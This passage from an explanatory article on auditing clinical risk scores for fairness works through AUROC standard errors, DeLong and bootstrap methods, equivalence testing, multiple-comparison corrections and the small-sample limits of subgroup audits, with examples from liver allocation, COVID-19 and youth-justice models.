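Critics also object that patients and doctors cannot see how the score works. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued for transparent algorithms whose decisions people can understand. A formal review has since recommended changes. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease often diagnosed in early adulthood, responded to a draft of the review in September 2025. In that response, *NLOS*, it supports the proposals to base the score on need and to stop using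 age as an unadjusted variable. It also agrees with the review that risk of death alone does not capture need. It wants the new score to include quality of life, but accepts that there is no validated way to measure this for the purpose yet. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, the committee has finished its work, and Ian Rowe, one of the 2023 critics, will help lead the implementation.

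Comparing AUROCs by age would have added little to this dispute. Both survival models could have high C statistics and still produce the wrong order of benefit when combined. Suppose one patient would live 900 days without a transplant and 1,600 with one, while another would live 600 and 1,400. The second patient gains 800 days and the first gains 700. If the waiting-list model halved every prediction, its C statistic would not change, but the predicted benefits would become 1,150 days for the first patient and 1,100 for the second, so the first would rank higher. Calibration therefore affects the order, even within a group, when a score subtracts one prediction from another.

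### Ways to check a label

The simplest check is to repeat the audit with several outcomes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. If the groups' positions change with the outcome used, somebody has to decide which outcome is closest to the programme's purpose. If the positions stay the same, that is reassuring only if the outcomes have different flaws as measures of need. Costs, diagnoses and prescriptions all depend on contact with care, so they can all give the same result while understating the needs of people who rarely see a doctor. The count of chronic conditions has this weakness too, so if doctors missed more illness among Black patients, the true difference at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

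Measurements of the body depend less on a doctor's judgement or a patient's spending. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. But a hospital has these results only for patients it tested, whereas the diabetes survey tested a sample of the whole population. A hospital could do something similar by following Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' suggestion to collect the true outcome for a subset of people, even if there are too few to train a model. Comparing groups this way assumes that a given test result means the same thing in each group, which is not true of creatinine in women and men.

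An auditor who cannot collect better data can calculate how many cases the records would have to miss to explain a gap in AUROC. Suppose the measured AUROC is 0.80 in group A, where records are complete, and 0.75 in group B. The formula for missed cases shows that the true AUROCs could be equal if one in six of group B's recorded non-cases were really cases. If 10% of group B have a recorded diagnosis, doctors would have to have missed 15 cases for every 10 they found. That may be plausible for depression but not for heart attacks. The calculation assumes that doctors miss cases at random, and the example with frequent visitors shows how misleading the result can be when they don't.

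Successful treatment can also distort a label. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists such intervention effects among the known problems with models that support decisions. If a programme keeps a high-scoring patient out of hospital, the patient is recorded as a non-case and the score seems wrong. A group that gets more help could therefore have a lower measured AUROC. Obermeyer and colleagues checked that the care-management programme did not have a large effect on the health measures they used.

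In their review, Matos and colleagues found 15 fairness measures that don't use recorded outcomes. They argue that comparing AUROCs is justified only if the auditor accepts the recorded outcomes as a fair picture of the population, and that measures without outcomes are more appropriate when the records may reflect unequal access to care. The simplest of these measures compares the share of each group that gets a place, and equal shares count as fair even if one group has more illness. A more careful version compares patients with the same recorded illnesses, but an underdiagnosed group will look healthier than it is, so its small share of places will seem fair.

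## Telling a real gap from chance

An audit covers only some of the patients a score will rank, so the AUROCs it measures can be off even when every outcome is recorded correctly. Two groups with the same true AUROC will rarely have the same AUROC in a sample, and a real gap can disappear by chance. An auditor's ability to tell a real gap from a chance one depends mainly on the number of cases in the smaller group.

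### Why cases matter more than patients

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. For an AUROC of *A*, with *n*₁ cases and *n*₀ non-cases,

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀).

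*Q*₁ is the chance that two random cases both outrank the same non-case, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random case outranks two non-cases. Hanley and McNeil approximated them as *A* / (2 − *A*) and 2*A*² / (1 + *A*). For an AUROC of 0.80, these are 0.667 and 0.711. A group of 1,000 patients with 30 cases then has

SE² = (0.16 + 29 × 0.0267 + 969 × 0.0711) / (30 × 970) = 0.0024,

so the standard error is about 0.049. Nearly all of it comes from the last term, which works out at about 0.0711 / 30 and so depends on the number of cases. Adding 1,000 more non-cases would leave the standard error at 0.049. Having 60 cases among the original 1,000 patients would reduce it to 0.035.

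The table compares groups of different sizes with a larger group of 10,000 patients, 300 of them cases. Every group has an AUROC of 0.80 and a base rate of 3%.

| Cases in the smaller group | Patients in the smaller group | Standard error of its AUROC | 95% interval for the gap, either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 333 | 0.085 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.049 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 3,333 | 0.027 | 0.06 |
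| 300 | 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

With 30 cases in the smaller group, an auditor can easily miss a moderate gap. If the true AUROCs were 0.80 in the larger group and 0.70 in the smaller one, a standard test would find a significant difference only about 43% of the time. The gap would have to be about 0.16 for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

Hanley and McNeil also calculated how many patients a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.80, each group needs 158 cases and 158 non-cases. For a difference between 0.75 and 0.80, each group needs 565 of each. These figures are for a test that can detect a difference in one direction only, so an auditor who doesn't know in advance which group has the lower AUROC needs more patients.

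### The DeLong method

The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes a particular shape for the distribution of scores. Most researchers now use a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988) published, which estimates the standard error from the patients' actual order. It has four steps, shown here with the original table of eight patients:

1. For each case, find the share of non-cases with lower scores, counting ties as half. The shares are 1 for A, 0.8 for C and 0.6 for E.
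2. For each non-case, find the share of cases with higher scores. The shares are 1/3 for B, 2/3 for D, and 1 for F, G and H. Both sets of shares average 0.80, which is the AUROC.
3. Calculate the variance of each set, which is 0.040 for the cases and 0.089 for the non-cases.
4. Divide each variance by the number of patients in the set and add the results. This gives 0.040 / 3 + 0.089 / 5 = 0.031, and the square root, 0.18, is the standard error.

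To compare two separate groups, the auditor does this for each group and, as MedCalc's *Comparison of ROC Curves* explains, calculates

*z* = (AUROC₁ − AUROC₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level.

DeLong and colleagues designed their test mainly to compare two scores on the same patients. The two AUROCs then tend to rise and fall together, so the formula needs an extra term. That term is zero when comparing women with men, because they are different patients. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin-cancer models, describes using the same-patients version to compare groups and the separate-patients version to compare models, when it should be the reverse.

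For the eight patients, a simple 95% interval would be 0.80 ± 0.35, which extends to 1.15 even though an AUROC cannot exceed 1. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* (Schalk et al., 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to calculate the interval for the log odds of the AUROC and convert it back. Here that gives 0.32 to 0.97.

The two formulas usually give similar answers. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* compared them on 40 sets of results from drug-discovery software and found the largest disagreements in those with only 8 and 16 positives. With so few positives, DeLong's estimate of the standard error is unreliable.

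### The bootstrap and repeated records

The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling. Petersen and colleagues took all the test records from a group, drew a new sample of the same size with replacement, and calculated its AUROC. They did this 200 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To get an interval for a gap, an auditor resamples each group separately and records the difference in AUROC each time. Free software such as pROC (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) can calculate intervals and compare ROC curves.

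If a group has eight cases, every bootstrap sample reuses only those eight, some of them several times. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a study of credit scores, found that with fewer than 20 defaulters, all the intervals it tested contained the true AUROC less often than their stated confidence level implied. Intervals based on a normal distribution came closest to that level.

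Both methods must be adjusted when one patient contributes several records. Suppose the 30 cases in the earlier example are three visits each by 10 people, and each person's score hardly changes between visits. The audit then effectively has 10 cases, and the standard error is about 0.085 instead of 0.049. The suicide models have this problem because they score visits rather than patients. The 21 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients that preceded a suicide may have come from fewer than 21 people.

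One solution is to resample people and keep all of each person's records together, as *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) does with students who answered many questions. Another is to keep one record per person. Ismukhamedova and colleagues used only each patient's first intensive-care stay, which reduced 94,458 stays to 65,366. This makes the records independent, but the audit doesn't measure how well the score works on later stays.

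### When "no significant difference" becomes "equitable"

The most common mistake is to treat a gap that is not statistically significant as evidence of no gap. In *A 12-hospital prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support prognostic algorithm*, Lupei, Li and colleagues (2022) tested a model that predicts severe COVID-19, meaning intensive care, ventilation or death. In live use in emergency departments, its AUROC was 0.94 for Black patients (95% interval 0.82 to 1.0) and 0.82 for White patients (0.78 to 0.86). They reported no significant difference and concluded that the model performed equitably.

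The gap is 0.12, twice the gap between Asian and Black patients in the PREVENT study. Its 95% interval, estimated from the published intervals, runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.25. The results are therefore compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one in Black patients' favour. Only 239 of the 2,174 patients were Black, and the paper doesn't report how many of them became severely ill. The overall rate would give about 27, but the width of their published interval implies about seven under the Hanley–McNeil formula.

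Some of the other results seem inconsistent with the claim that every p-value was above 0.05. The AUROC was 0.94 for Asian patients (0.90 to 0.99) and 0.96 for Hispanic patients (0.91 to 1.0). Neither interval overlaps the one for White patients, and by the formula *z* is about 4 for both gaps. Lupei and colleagues do not name the test they used. The model seems to have ranked White patients less accurately than these two groups, although case mix could explain that without any fault in the model.

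Overlapping intervals are harder to judge by eye. If two groups have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.74, each with a standard error of 0.02, their 95% intervals overlap slightly, but *z* is 2.1 and the difference is significant. This is a drawback of Petersen and colleagues' advice to report an interval for each group, rather than differences or test results, so that experts in the field can judge for themselves. The advice helps prevent a false verdict of equality, but readers will compare the groups anyway, so an auditor should also report the interval for the gap.

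### Testing for equality

To show that two AUROCs are nearly equal, an auditor has to define "nearly" before looking at the results. Suppose the margin is 0.05. An equivalence test at the 5% level rules out a larger gap in either direction if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% because the test makes two one-sided comparisons, each at 5%. In the COVID-19 study, the 90% interval for the gap between Black and White patients reaches about 0.23, so the study would not have shown equivalence.

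Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats the purpose, because a wide enough margin makes almost any result look like equality. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found that adding heart tracings and radiology reports did not measurably improve their model. They had set no margin in advance, so they described their intervals as "confidence limits, not equivalence bounds".

An equivalence test also gives developers a reason to collect more data. A developer with few Black patients in the test set is likely to "pass" an ordinary test but would fail an equivalence test. The drawback is that an equivalence test needs a lot of data. If two groups both have a true AUROC of 0.80 and a base rate of 3%, each needs about 490 cases for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 0.05. A small group may therefore have too few cases to show that a score is equally accurate for it, even when it is.

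### Many groups at once

Audits often compare a dozen groups or more. If 20 independent tests compare groups whose true AUROCs are equal, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Chance also produces a gap between the highest and lowest AUROC. With five groups, each with 1,000 patients including 30 cases, and a true AUROC of 0.80 in every group, that gap would average about 0.11. A rule that accepts gaps of up to 0.05 would usually fail this score, even though its true AUROC is the same in every group.

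The simplest correction for multiple testing, Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit flags. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 44 tests. The paper also uses a permutation test, which shuffles people's group labels many times to estimate how large a gap can arise by chance.

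Corrections for multiple testing make real gaps harder to detect. In the earlier example with 30 cases and a true gap of 0.10, a Bonferroni correction for 10 tests would reduce the chance of detection from 43% to about 15%. An auditor can limit this loss of power by choosing a few important comparisons in advance and describing the rest as exploratory.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) audited a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. They compared each of many groups with everyone outside it, using the DeLong test for separate samples and a Bonferroni correction, and reported only one significant AUROC gap. But the AUROC was 0.88 ± 0.01 for people up to 60 and 0.83 ± 0.01 for older people. A gap of 0.05 between such precise estimates should easily remain significant after the correction, so here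 too the published intervals are more informative than the test results.

### Overlapping groups and missing race

A score may work well for women, for Black patients and for older patients, but badly for older Black women. Matos and colleagues give the example of an 80-year-old Black woman whose disadvantages may not appear in separate audits of age, race and sex. But such combined groups often contain few cases. If 30 of a hospital's 300 cases are Black patients, half of those are women and a third of the women are over 75, then that group has only five cases. With an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error would be about 0.12.

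*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a "no-power" zone, the range of group sizes in which a test could not detect even the largest disparity. The paper studies differences in how often a model selects people, but the idea also applies to AUROC. An auditor can calculate in advance which combinations of age, race and sex have too few cases to test, then report them as untested. Leaving them out would make it look as if there were no reason to worry about them.

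Missing race data make the groups even smaller and can bias the result. Suppose 30 Black cases have a recorded race and, on average, outrank 80% of Black non-cases. Another 10 Black cases have no recorded race and outrank only 60% on average. The published AUROC would be 0.80. If non-cases with and without a recorded race had similar scores, the true figure would be (30 × 0.80 + 10 × 0.60) / 40 = 0.75. The confidence interval would not account for this error, and a larger sample with the same pattern of missing records would not reduce it.

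Lupei and colleagues put patients who declined to give their race in a separate group, which was larger than either the Asian or the Hispanic group. That is better than dropping them, but the group probably contains people of several races. Its AUROC therefore reflects both how well the score ranks patients of the same race and how well it ranks patients of different races against each other. Often, race data are not available for an audit. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found that fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with information on race or ethnicity.

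### Checking what an audit could have found

Petersen and colleagues predicted whether young people in Catalonia's youth-justice system would reoffend within five years of completing an educational programme. They used 20% of the 4,652 records for testing and examined 41 overlapping groups with at least 100 test records each. Uncertainty in the small groups was so high that they considered reliable statements about fairness "near-impossible".

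About a third of the young people reoffended, so a group of 100 had about 34 cases. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.70 in a group that size would extend about 0.11 either side. In the depression registry, where each group had at least 2,000 people, it would extend about 0.02 either side, which was precise enough to show that the groups' AUROCs really differed. Petersen and colleagues conclude that broad representation matters at least as much in the test data as in the training data.

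Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, propose an audit method that shows such limits. It flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. For each characteristic, such as age or insurance, it also calculates the smallest gap it would have an 80% chance of detecting, given the number of cases in the smallest group. It then divides the observed gap by this minimum detectable effect. A result below 1 is a warning that the audit may have had too little data.

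Roy and colleagues tested the method on invented patients with 16 diseases. Their main measure was the larger of two gaps at a cutoff, one in sensitivity and one in the false positive rate, and they used AUROC gaps only descriptively. For age, the gap averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any disease. But the minimum detectable effect was 0.33, so they say the result is not evidence that the model treats age groups equally. The gap divided by its minimum detectable effect predicted how often a patient characteristic reached significance better than the gap alone did (rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.56).

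The warning is too broad, however. It applied to 12 of the 15 characteristics, but seven of those 12 had significant gaps for all 16 diseases. One likely reason is that the calculation uses only the cases in the smallest group, while the largest gap may be between bigger groups or in the false positive rate. The minimum detectable effect is most useful for interpreting a nonsignificant result. When a gap is significant despite the warning, the auditor should check the estimate's precision but shouldn't dismiss the gap.

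### How large a gap should matter?

Statistical significance does not show whether a gap is important. With 30,000 cases in each group, a gap of 0.005 would be significant, although it would mean missing only about one more case in every 100. There is no agreed figure for when an AUROC gap is too large, and the 0.03 and 0.05 that some audits use are conventions. Petersen and colleagues leave the decision to experts in the field, and Matos and colleagues doubt that a gap of a given size means the same thing at every level of AUROC.

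A programme could instead start with the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose it decides that no group should have more than five extra missed cases per 100 cases. That limit corresponds to an AUROC gap of about 0.026 under the bell-curve model, if the better-served group has an AUROC of 0.80 and the score flags 10% of non-cases in each group. A programme that prevents deaths might set a stricter limit than one that offers reminder calls. The auditor can check the conversion by comparing the groups' sensitivity at the cutoff set by the programme's actual capacity, although that estimate will also be imprecise if there are few cases.

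A margin chosen this way will often be too small to test. Showing equivalence within 0.026 would take about 1,800 cases in each group, and a hospital that sees 30 cases a year in a group would need 60 years to collect them. Twenty such hospitals could collect them in three years by pooling their records. Until then, an audit could still reveal a very large gap, but a hospital that uses the score should tell its clinicians that nobody knows whether the score works as well for that group as for others.
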